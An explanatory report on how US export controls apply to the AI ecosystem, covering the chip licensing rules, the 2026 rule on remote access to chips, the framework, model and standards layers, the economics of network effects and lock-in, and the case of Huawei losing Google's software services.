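# Export controls on AI software ecosystems: frameworks, developer adoption and standards bodies

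## Export controls and the parts of an AI ecosystem

An export control is a rule that requires government permission to send goods, software or technical know-how to certain countries or people, or for certain uses. Governments have long used such rules to keep weapons and their components away from enemies. Since October 2022 the United States has also used them to slow the development of artificial intelligence in China, mostly by restricting the specialised chips that companies use to train and run large AI models.

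Besides chips, an AI developer depends on the software that programs them, the libraries engineers use to build models, the models themselves, the sites where people find and download models, and the technical standards that companies and governments agree on. Together with the developers who use and maintain them, these make up an ecosystem. Some argue that American policy should focus more on this ecosystem and less on chips. How far it could do so depends partly on which parts of the ecosystem export law can regulate.

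### How an American export control works

The State Department licenses weapons exports, the Treasury runs financial sanctions, and the Commerce Department controls exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Most commercial AI falls under Commerce's authority, as Cremean explains in *AI Export Controls* (2025), a law-review study of ECRA.

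The EAR apply to items, meaning commodities, software and technology. An exporter first classifies the item using the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled type a code called an export control classification number. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090. The code and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence. If so, BIS reviews the application under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case judgement. Depending on that policy, the licence requirement can amount to paperwork or to a ban.

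The need for a licence can also depend on the buyer. Exports to foreign organisations on the Entity List need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. BIS added Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, and 68 of its affiliates on 16 May 2019. According to Cremean, the list's entries for Chinese companies with military affiliations rose from 130 in 2018 to 532 in 2022. Even if the buyer is not listed and the item has no special code, an exporter may need a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that the item is going to a prohibited use.

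An export can take place without anything crossing a border. If a company in California shows controlled source code to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen, the disclosure counts as an export to China under the EAR. Because of this rule on "deemed exports", a software company's hiring can raise licensing questions, though not for foreigners who hold US permanent residence.

BIS can also act without a public rule, by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter that requires a licence for specified exports. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, received one covering its A100 and H100 chips in August 2022, about six weeks before BIS issued its first general rule on AI chips.

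Finally, the EAR cover some goods made in other countries. A foreign product is covered if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of it, usually 25 percent. The foreign direct product rule also covers certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly all advanced chip plants use American tools, so BIS can regulate a chip that a Taiwanese plant makes for a Chinese customer. In 2020 it used this power to cut Huawei off from its main chip manufacturer. In May 2025 BIS warned that even using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" the EAR, according to *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (Mondaq, 2025). The theory is that anyone who knowingly handles a chip made in breach of the rules may also be in breach.

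### The chip rules from 2022 to 2025

The rules of 7 October 2022 restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the machines that make them. BIS judged chips by both computing performance and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips for the Chinese market that computed about as fast as the originals but had slower interconnects.

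BIS closed that loophole on 17 October 2023. It replaced the interconnect test with one based on performance density, which relates a chip's processing performance to its area. It also extended licensing to 43 countries, to catch shipments routed to China through other countries, and added 13 organisations to the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The licence requirement also began to depend on where a company's parent was based, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed the same permission as its head office.

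A further rule in December 2024 extended the controls to more foreign-made goods. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. Four months later, it said it would not enforce the rule. By then there was a fairly settled pattern in which BIS set a technical threshold, companies designed or shipped products to get around it, and BIS revised it.

### One chip, from sale to licence decision

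In December 2025, policy partly reversed. For example, suppose that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, wants to buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

Nvidia begins with classification, for which it needs the chip's total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The factor of two counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion such operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The 2023 rule set its main threshold at 4,800, so the H200 falls under 3A090 and a sale to China needs a licence.

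Until January 2026, BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, and on 13 January BIS changed its review policy to match. Case-by-case review now applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Nvidia's newer and faster chips exceed those limits.

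According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), an applicant must show that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, that the Chinese purchaser screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. The easier review covers only exports from the United States. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so it first enters the United States, where it incurs a 25 percent tariff, as Gibson Dunn describes in *The Trump Administration's New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026), before it is exported to China. ECRA forbids the government to charge for a licence application, which is probably why the government takes its share as an import duty.

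BIS then decides whether to approve the sale. It approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million AI chips that companies had asked to sell to China, or about a quarter, according to figures in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered the H200 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI325X. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that it also approved 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, which is separate from the Entity List and did not prevent the approvals.

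Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the committee in July 2026 that "very few" shipments had taken place despite the approvals, according to the South China Morning Post's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals*. Nvidia has since said it no longer ships H200s to China. The figure of 879,000 therefore measures what Washington was willing to let companies sell, and is a poor guide to how much computing power Chinese companies gained.

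### The rule of 16 November 2026

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced AI chip may still be able to rent time on one. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of these chips, partly because data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) targeted this trade in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule released on 16 November 2026 and in force since 19 November. The rule uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where earlier rules used "AI", because an executive order changed the term.

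Its main provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. A seller anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China, Russia and Iran. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit. Fewer of Nvidia's newer chips are needed, 334 B200s or 223 B300s according to National Law Review. That is a small installation by industry standards, and Tencent's approved direct purchases come to nearly 200 times as much.

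Linked data centres that share work count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading the chips over several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement also covers a later change of use, such as taking on a Chinese customer after the chips have arrived, and the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply. Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

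Enforcement rests largely on the seller, who must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the operator will not or cannot say, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the restricted use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. BIS can also impose the requirement directly by sending a particular party an is-informed letter (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

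There are sizeable exceptions. Computing for commercial recommender systems, which rank products in an online shop or posts on a social network, needs no licence. Data centres inside the United States are not covered, because a chip installed there has not left the country. BIS reviews applications case by case and, as Legal 500 points out in *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), has not explained what will count for or against an applicant.

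The same rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of countries where advanced chips need a licence regardless of the buyer, bringing the total from about 40 to about 45. BIS sees a raised risk in all five that chips will be re-exported to prohibited destinations. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt in these five countries if the exporter files reports. BIS also tightened the checks that chip factories must make on their customers' designs and formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

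BIS may not have had the power to do all this. It had earlier advised that providing computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over remote access, and WilmerHale infers in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS then thought it needed a new statute. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already restricted such rentals. Morrison Foerster calls its claims about past arrangements contestable, and given the earlier advice they seem weaker than that word suggests. Still, BIS can base its authority on the chip that provides the rented computing, which was subject to the EAR when it left the factory and remains so, whereas further up the stack there is often no such object.

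### The layers of the stack and who controls them

The AI stack is the set of layers on which an AI application rests. The bottom layer is the chip, such as Nvidia's H200. Nvidia designs it in California, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and BIS can block its sale. Few companies are involved, and each chip is a physical object that can be counted.

CUDA, the next layer, is Nvidia's proprietary software for programming its chips. Nvidia alone writes it and sets the terms of use, so the American government would have a single company to regulate. CUDA runs only on Nvidia hardware, and years of code written for it make switching to another supplier expensive. Huawei's counterpart for its Ascend chips is CANN.

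Most developers rarely use CUDA directly. They work in a framework, a software library for building and training models. The best-known framework is PyTorch, which engineers at Facebook, now Meta, created. In 2022 Meta handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. Maintainers decide which changes enter the official version, but the code is public and anyone may use, copy and alter it. The published exclusion in the EAR leaves most published software outside the rules.

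Control over a model depends on how its developer releases it. A company that keeps the trained parameters on its own servers can refuse a customer or close an account. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases open-weight models, meaning that it publishes the parameters for anyone to download and run. DeepSeek cannot recall the copies, and BIS has even less control over them because the developer is Chinese.

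People usually find such models on a hosting site. Hugging Face, the largest for AI models, is an American company and must follow American law. It can remove a file or block a user, but it has no control over copies on other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

No single government controls international technical standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. It was written by a joint committee of two international standards bodies, whose members are national organisations, including an American and a Chinese one, with one vote each. The US government can influence what Americans do in the committee, but it has no veto over the text.

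### Component control and ecosystem control

A component control is an export control on a physical input, such as AI chips or the machines that make them. An ecosystem control is a measure meant to influence which software, platforms, models or standards developers use and help to write. Component controls are an established practice, with classification numbers, performance thresholds and an office that issues licences. Ecosystem controls are a policy idea, with no single statute behind them and scattered precedents. The Huawei listing covered American software as well as hardware. In January 2020 BIS controlled one narrow kind of AI software, for the automatic analysis of satellite and aerial images. The AI Diffusion Rule contained a control on the parameters of certain advanced models, which BIS never enforced and has now deleted.

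A government can also pursue an ecosystem policy without restrictions, by promoting its companies' products abroad or simply allowing their sale. When BIS opened the way for H200 exports, Kessler defended the decision by saying that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". On that reasoning, an ecosystem policy can favor selling the same chip that a component control would restrict.

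ECRA gives BIS room to control more AI software. The statute covers "emerging and foundational technologies", AI software plausibly counts as both, and courts generally defer to the government on exports. But the statute also directs regulators to consider whether foreign countries are developing the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad. Cremean thinks that many controls on AI software would fail on these grounds, mainly because so much of the code is already public, and that this is why BIS has imposed so few. The same considerations apply to chips, where Cremean also expects controls to have only limited benefits.

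## Deciding what a control should achieve and which layer it should reach

Whether a control is worth having depends on what the government wants from it, and arguments about AI exports mix at least four aims. One is to deny a rival some capability, such as the computing power to train a leading model. Another is to keep the rival's companies dependent on American products, so that Washington can monitor them or cut them off later. A third is to stop the rival's stack from spreading to third countries, where sales would give the rival revenue and users. A fourth is to keep influence over technical standards, since a company whose products already follow a standard has less to redesign than its competitors.

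All four appear in recent American policy. The chip rules of October 2022 aimed at denial. Kessler's ecosystem argument for the H200 sales rests at least partly on dependence. The American AI Exports Program is mainly concerned with third countries, and the government uses it to promote full-stack export packages that bundle American hardware, data tools, models, security and applications. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* quotes the White House's AI Action Plan, which presents the programme as a way to keep other countries from "turn[ing] to our rivals". CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) reports that two of those rivals, Huawei and Alibaba, market "AI in a box" to less technically sophisticated buyers and claim that it combines Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud and ready-trained models.

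Many people expect standards to follow sales. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that American ways of developing and using AI will travel with the technology. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) describes a similar method in telecoms, where Chinese companies deploy a technology at home, point to its success, and then press for global standards that suit them. In 2025 Brazil, India and countries across the EU signalled that they would follow China in giving the upper part of the 6 GHz radio band to mobile broadband, whereas the United States has opened the whole band to unlicensed Wi-Fi. Although this case concerns radio spectrum rather than AI, it suggests that a country can influence standards without excluding anyone from a committee.

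*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), based on dozens of interviews with companies, officials and academics, divides the American debate into three strategies. Supporters of control would keep the best chips and models within a small group of allies, leaving out countries such as India and the United Arab Emirates. Supporters of diffusion would sell widely and fast, because the first supplier in a market is hard to dislodge. Supporters of leverage would use other countries' need for American products to bargain for something in return, perhaps security rules for data centres, distance from Huawei or a vote at the UN. Control extends denial to many countries besides China, while diffusion serves the aims concerning third countries and standards.

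Much of the disagreement between supporters of control and supporters of diffusion depends on how quickly they expect AI to change the world. If AI is about to transform military and economic power, even a short delay to a rival could be decisive and worth losing an export market. A lead of a year or two matters much less if AI spreads over decades, as electricity did, and it then matters more whose industries adopt it. Developments since 2024 favour the shorter forecast. Rhodium Group reports that leading labs have begun to use their own models to speed up work on the next ones. But companies and armies can be slow to adopt what labs produce quickly, so the question remains open.

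A single rule that pursues several aims may serve none of them well. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) described the AI Diffusion Rule as an attempt to balance control, promotion of American products and leverage for deals with individual countries. BIS soon abandoned it. The American AI Exports Program has the same problem. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (GPPi, 2026) reports that officials at Commerce, State and the White House science office appear to disagree, even within each department, about how to engage other countries on AI, and that the tension between promoting exports and controlling them persists.

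### Going without a product or depending on it

No policy can deny a product to a rival's developers and keep them dependent on it at the same time, because they are dependent only if they use it so heavily that leaving would set them back. If BIS refuses every licence for an Nvidia chip, a Chinese lab gains no computing power from it, but the lab's engineers also stop writing software for it and start writing for whatever chips they can get. If BIS approves every licence, the engineers stay with Nvidia's CUDA, but the lab gets the computing power.

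A government can try to compromise by denying China the newest chips and offering an older one, which is roughly what the H200 policy does. For this to work, the older chip must be good enough that developers prefer it to Huawei's Ascend, but not so good that it lets them catch up. Such a chip may not exist, and the range of suitable chips narrows as Huawei improves, because the minimum performance needed to compete rises.

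Denial can also hinder the third-country aim. The November 2026 rule makes advanced chips harder to buy in Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where the United States wants to sell its stack.

In their influential political science article *Weaponised Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) describe what a government can do with dependence. They observe that most traffic in global networks of money and information runs through a few hubs, because a hub with many connections attracts more of them. A government with legal authority over a hub can gather information on whoever uses it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could observe every inmate. The government can also stop someone from using the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

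To use a hub against other countries, a government needs both the hub on its territory and laws and agencies that can make the operator comply. In financial messaging, the United States and its European allies together had both, so they could use SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions, to watch adversaries and to exclude them. On the internet, American agencies collected enormous amounts of data from domestic companies. But the government had no institution that could make those companies cut off other countries, and several administrations thought that an open network served American interests better.

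The theory fits some layers of the AI stack much better than others. A hosted model is a hub, since every request passes through the provider's servers and the provider can refuse it. A framework such as PyTorch runs on the developer's own machine, so an engineer in Shenzhen who has a copy can use it without contacting anyone in America. Many people can therefore depend on a framework without it being a hub where a government could watch or stop them. The published exclusion also removes most of the legal power to restrict it. Chips fall in between, because BIS can block the next sale, but a chip already delivered keeps working and ordinarily sends no information to Washington.

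Using a chokepoint tends to weaken it. In 2018 the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its American suppliers, which appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its whole reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman argue that states stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They see the possible defection of allies as a larger danger to American power, because allies are better able than most to set up alternatives. AI has seen a similar reaction on a small scale. Rhodium Group found that when an export-control action abruptly shut off Anthropic's Fable 5 model for all users in 2026, companies and middle powers took it as a reason to want models they could run themselves.

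Dallas, in *Rethinking Export Controls*, warns against "mirage" chokepoints, which analysts infer from a large American share of the world market but which may not exist. The inference is sound if the product belongs to a linear supply chain and the rival needs the chain's final product. Otherwise, companies can redesign the product, reach the same goal another way or take their research in a new direction. A high market share is therefore weaker evidence of what people would do without a product than of how many use it now.

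### What a control can reach at each layer

The layers differ in ways that largely decide which aims a control could serve.

| | AI chips | Frameworks | Models | Standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone count the units? | Yes, apart from smuggled ones | No; download figures miss later copies | Hosted: accounts and requests. Open-weight: downloads, but not copies | No units, only members and adopters |
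| Can users copy it? | No; making one takes an advanced factory | Yes, freely and usually legally | Hosted: not directly, though a rival can train on its outputs. Open-weight: yes | Yes; anyone can obtain and follow the text |
| How many suppliers are there? | Very few at several steps | Several, mostly with public code | A handful at the frontier, more close behind | A few recognised bodies with many members |
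| How long does a substitute take? | Many years | No time for a copy, years for an equal community | Days to change provider, months or more to match the best | Years to agree on and spread |
| Can a government reverse the control? | In law, yes; the rival's new factories remain | In law, yes; a separate version may live on | Hosted: quickly, though customers may not return. Open-weight: nobody can recall a release | It can let people back in, but texts agreed without them stand |
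| Who bears the cost? | Chip sellers and the buyers they lose | Developers in many countries, and firms that rely on outside contributors | Excluded customers, and the provider that loses them | Companies missing from the drafting |

The evidence is firmest for the chip entries. According to Rhodium Group, TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than 7 nanometres is over 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which lets a processor fetch data fast enough to stay busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold about 85 percent of that market, and the American company Micron has the rest. American rules forbid the sale of this memory to China, and the Chinese manufacturer CXMT has yet to prove that it can make it in volume.

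Rhodium Group estimates that China could produce enough processor dies in 2027 for 1.2 million Ascend chips on pessimistic assumptions and more than 6 million on optimistic ones, though a lack of memory may keep the number of finished chips below either figure. Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the four quarters through the third quarter of 2025, so China's output in 2027 might be a fifth of that or might equal it. That is a wide range to base a policy on, but nobody can produce even a comparable estimate for frameworks, because factory capacity doesn't limit how many copies exist.

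Scarcity at home also keeps Chinese chips out of third countries. Huawei reportedly tried to place small numbers of Ascend chips in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but the efforts failed under the threat of an American reaction. In this respect, denial and the third-country aim support each other. But competition can move to another layer. Partly because they lack computing power, Chinese developers have turned to cheap open-weight models, which run on whatever hardware the user has. In 2025, Chinese open-weight models made up 41 percent of model downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 31 percent for American models, according to Rhodium Group.

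Models are unlikely to create much dependence, because changing model provider is far easier than replacing hardware and many companies already run several models side by side. Withholding a hosted model can still deny a rival a capability for as long as the rival has nothing as good. Rhodium Group estimates from a composite of more than 50 benchmarks that Chinese models have trailed American ones by between three and fourteen months since 2023, which suggests roughly how long such a denial might last.

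Analysts usually estimate the cost of a control by adding up lost sales. Dallas objects that dealing with a company gives American firms access to its suppliers, its users and the makers of complementary products, as well as revenue. Some of the closest cooperation involves no sale, as when chip factories work with the firms that write chip-design software. Because open frameworks such as PyTorch are not sold, firms' relationships around them consist almost entirely of such cooperation, which is awkward to regulate with a list of controlled products.

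### Why developers stay with a stack

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) covers the economics behind dependence. It studies goods that become more useful as more people use them. Some of these network effects are direct, as when a telephone becomes more useful because more people have one. Others are indirect. Someone buying a personal computer in 1985 cared how many others had bought the same kind, because programmers wrote more software for popular machines. CUDA's advantage is mostly indirect.

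In the model, a buyer chooses the brand with the largest value of

r + v(yᵉ) − p

Here r is what the good is worth to the buyer on its own, p is the price, yᵉ is the network size the buyer expects, and v is the extra value that comes from the network. Buyers have to guess this size because they choose before they know what everyone else will do. Katz and Shapiro look for outcomes in which the guess proves correct, and with incompatible products there can be several. The same costs and tastes may support a market with one firm or many. If buyers expect a firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate.

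A control can therefore have effects before it comes into force. A Chinese developer who expects Nvidia's chips to be unobtainable in two years has a reason to leave CUDA now, even if BIS never issues the rule.

If two products are compatible, their users form a single network, and the smaller firm is no longer at a disadvantage for having fewer users. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks therefore tend to oppose compatibility, while firms with small ones tend to want it. A small firm may build an adapter without its rival's consent. Software that let programs written for CUDA run well on Ascend chips would be such an adapter, and it would weaken American leverage even if no developer rewrote any code. Standards depend on the same mechanism. *Path Dependence*, an article in an online encyclopedia of economic history, gives the example of a railway, which benefits more from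 a track gauge when the railways it connects to use the same gauge.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows that the order in which people adopt competing technologies can decide which one prevails. In its model, people arrive one at a time and choose technology A or B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more attractive with each adopter. According to *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a note on the website of a journal of social simulation, someone who prefers B will choose A once A's lead in adopters exceeds the strength of that preference divided by the value of one more adopter, and from then on everyone chooses A.

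Suppose that people value their favourite technology, A or B, at 21 points more than the other, and that each adopter adds 2 points to a technology's value. Once one technology leads by 11 adopters, every new adopter chooses it, because the lead is worth 22 points. When A and B have equal numbers of adopters, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of only five, which may arise by chance, raises A's chance to 16/22, or about 73 percent, by the standard formula for a random walk between two barriers.

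The winning technology need not be the better one, and Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies would not easily dislodge it. A government that cares about third countries should therefore act early, while few people there have chosen a technology. Klemperer (2005), surveying this literature in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, makes the related point that early adopters' preferences count for more than later adopters' and that government purchasing matters more than usual.

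Unlike the adopters in Arthur's model, who choose once and never leave, real developers can leave, but they face switching costs. In Klemperer's definition, a switching cost arises when a customer has made an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it for another. Learning a programming tool and writing a large body of code for one kind of chip are both such investments. Switching costs hold a user in place even if nobody else uses the product, whereas network effects hold a group together even if its members face no switching costs. *Coordination and Lock-In*, a longer survey by Klemperer and the economist Joseph Farrell, treats both as sources of lock-in, where a user would lose more than they gain by changing to another stack, even if the other stack is as good.

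Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that other economists have modelled network externalities badly and applied the idea too widely, and that ownership and contracts can often solve the problem. Someone who would profit from a better network can pay people to join it. Klemperer calls the view that network effects are generally insignificant "probably a minority one". But the objection has some force here, because both Huawei and the Chinese government have reason to pay developers to move.

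### An illustrative switching calculation

A small model with illustrative numbers shows how a temporary ban can have a lasting effect. A developer values a stack at its quality, plus 6 times its share of developers, minus 4 if the developer has to switch to it. Stack A, the American one, has quality 10 and a 90 percent share. Stack B, the domestic one, has quality 7 and a 10 percent share. A ban on A moves every developer in the country to B, and the government that imposed the ban later lifts it.

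| Developer's situation | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ban, using A | 10 + 5.4 = 15.4 | 7 + 0.6 − 4 = 3.6 |
| After the ban, using B; only the domestic network counts | 10 + 0 − 4 = 6 | 7 + 6 = 13 |
| After the ban, using B; the world network counts and 70% of it uses A | 10 + 4.2 − 4 = 10.2 | 7 + 1.8 = 8.8 |

Before the ban, no developer on A has a reason to leave. During the ban, if only the domestic network counts, a developer who has just moved to B gets 7 + 6 − 4 = 9, which is 6.4 less than before. The 4 is subtracted only once, for the move itself. After that, B is worth 13 to the developer, who no longer depends on A, and the loss shrinks to 2.4 even though B has not improved.

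When the ban ends, a developer who cares only about colleagues and customers at home stays with B, because staying is worth 13 points and moving back to A alone is worth only 6. Even if everyone went back to A together, each would get 10 + 6 − 4 = 12, still less than 13. But a subsidy of just over 1 point each would be enough if all moved at once, while a developer moving alone would need more than 7.

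If the world network is the one that matters to the developer, it returns to A, which scores 10.2 against 8.8 for the alternative. The developer returns whenever A's share of the network it cares about is above 7/12, or about 58 percent. If a leaky or short ban leaves A above that share at home, most of the ban's effect would disappear once it was lifted.

A government can therefore repeal a control in a day and still fail to restore what it had before. How much it loses depends on whether the network that matters to users is global or domestic, which probably varies by layer. A researcher who shares PyTorch code with people in other countries belongs to a global network, while a company whose engineers, customers and cloud provider have all moved to Ascend chips belongs mostly to a domestic one. Users' failure to return may be acceptable if the aim was denial and the time gained was worth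 it, but if the aim was to exploit their dependence, the ban has destroyed that dependence.

The model assumes that all developers are alike, which is inconsistent with its own starting conditions. The 10 percent who use B at the start would gain by moving to A, so they must have preferences or obligations that the formula omits. The model also omits prices and adapters, and it makes developers choose one stack, although a company can maintain code for both so that it can switch back. It also leaves out the Chinese government, which could discourage or forbid a return whatever developers preferred.

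The model also holds quality fixed, which is probably its most serious omission. A ban gives the maker of B a captive market, with money and engineers to fix what users complain about. If B's quality rose from 7 to above 8.4, developers would stay with it even in the case where the world network counts. The 1.4 points needed are less than half of A's original lead.

Fear of another ban may also keep developers from returning to A. In the world-network case, a developer who returns gains 1.4 points but may have to incur the switching cost of 4 again. Counting only that cost, returning stops being worthwhile once the chance of a second ban exceeds 35 percent. A company that has already lost an American supplier overnight, as Huawei lost Google's Android services in 2019, has good reason to put the chance higher.

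## Withholding proprietary software and developer services

Google could cut Huawei off because Google owned the software. The owner of a program decides who may download it, who gets a licence key and who receives technical support, and a government with authority over the owner can force those decisions. The harm to a customer depends largely on how often it has to go back to the vendor.

### How a government cuts off software

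A regulator can restrict software by type or by customer. To restrict it by type, the regulator can use classification. According to the law firm Blank Rome (2024), BIS created two classes in December 2024, 3D992 and 3D993, for some chip-design programs, aimed mainly at China. To restrict software by customer, the regulator can use the Entity List. It can also combine the two approaches in an is-informed letter that names one product and one country.

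The vendor then has to withhold new copies and updates, and usually technical support, since answering a customer's question can transfer controlled technology. It must also withhold licence keys, the codes that unlock a program, often for a fixed term. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), gave a key the same classification as the program it unlocks, and singled out keys for chip-design tools as important. Galbraith and Weinberg (2025), in *U.S. Export Controls On Software License Keys*, point out that a vendor may need permission to renew a software licence even if the original sale needed none, for instance because BIS has since listed the customer.

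These steps take effect at very different speeds.

| What the vendor stops | Effect on a new customer | Effect on a customer who already has the software |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads and new accounts | Immediate: no legal way to start | None until the customer needs another copy |
| Licence keys | Immediate | The program stops when the current key expires; a perpetual licence never does |
| Updates | An old version at best | Slow: security holes and incompatibilities build up |
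| Technical support | Harder to get started | Small until something breaks |
| App-store access | Immediate: a new device has no official source of apps | Slow: installed apps keep running but grow old |

The timing of a control's effects is clearest for software that needs a licence key. If customers hold one-year licences with renewal dates spread evenly over the year, half of them lose the software within six months and all of them within twelve. BIS could ask vendors for the expiry dates before it acts and use them to estimate when the control would start to affect customers.

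Withholding software is less effective when copies are already installed, and governments sometimes deliberately allow support for those copies to continue. Six days after listing Huawei, the Commerce Department issued a temporary licence that allowed software updates and patches for existing equipment until 19 August 2019 (Goodwin, 2019). Unpatched phones and networks harm their users first, and many of Huawei's users were in countries friendly to the United States.

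Users who lose an official source may also find an unofficial one. In Iran, where sanctions restrict access to many American online services, iPhone owners get apps from clandestine stores, where neither Apple nor the US government chooses what is available. *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (2026) followed three of these stores for five and a half months.

### Google's services and Huawei's phones

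*Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021) explains that Android has two parts. The base is open-source code that any manufacturer may use. Most phones sold commercially also carry Google Mobile Services, a proprietary bundle that includes the Play Store, Maps, Chrome and programming interfaces for app developers. After the May 2019 listing, Huawei could still use the open-source code but lost access to Google Mobile Services.

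Huawei lost Google's bundle of apps only for new models. Google told Reuters that the Play Store and its security checks would keep working on phones people already owned, according to The World's *Google suspends some business with Huawei after Trump blacklist* (2019). The first phone affected was the Mate 30, due in September 2019, according to Which? (2019). In February 2020 Google confirmed that it could not work with Huawei on new models or supply Gmail, Maps, YouTube or the Play Store for them, though it was still updating the old ones.

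Buyers could try to install the missing apps themselves, but Google warned that such copies "will not work reliably" and that someone might have tampered with them (CnTechPost, 2020). Google also made manual installation harder by checking which processor a phone had, according to the Indian research centre CCAS.

Losing Google's services mattered little in China, because the government already blocked them and people used local ones, as Fortune (2019) noted. In the second quarter of 2019, Huawei's sales fell 16 percent in Europe, while its shipments in China rose 38 percent, which analysts attributed to patriotic buying, according to TechNode (2019). In the next quarter, Huawei shipped 41.5 million phones in China, 66 percent more than a year before, and held a record 42 percent of the market, according to the research firm Canalys. A Counterpoint analyst quoted by the IEEE ComSoc Technology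 Blog (2019) judged that these gains made up for the losses abroad.

The phones in both markets depended on the same chip supply, so the gap between the European and Chinese figures roughly shows what Google's services were worth to Huawei's foreign customers. It probably overstates their value, since patriotism raised the Chinese figure. Also, every Huawei phone in European shops still had the Play Store in the second quarter of 2019, so buyers seem to have been reacting to what they thought would happen next. Gartner (2019) found that Huawei's global sales fell sharply when the government announced the ban and improved slightly when the government deferred it.

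The losses abroad then grew. IDC, another research firm, counted 2.5 million Huawei phones sold in Western Europe in a period of 2020, down from 6.2 million in the same period of 2019, and its market share there fell from 20 to 8.8 percent, as CCAS reported. Across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Huawei's annual shipments fell from 68.5 million to 44 million, according to PhoneArena's *Xiaomi's market share soared last year in the EMEA region*.

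By late 2020, though, Huawei was also losing its chips under a rule that cut it off from its main chip manufacturer and affected every market. PhoneArena attributes the decline to both this rule and the loss of Google's software, and *Huawei slumps to 6th place in global smartphone shipments* (2021) also links it to the chip restrictions. Sales in China help separate the two effects, because they held up without Google for more than a year and collapsed only when chips ran short. Reuters' *Huawei smartphone shipments plummet amid US sanctions* (2021) reported that Huawei's domestic shipments fell 44 percent in the last quarter of 2020 and its share dropped from 38 to 22 percent.

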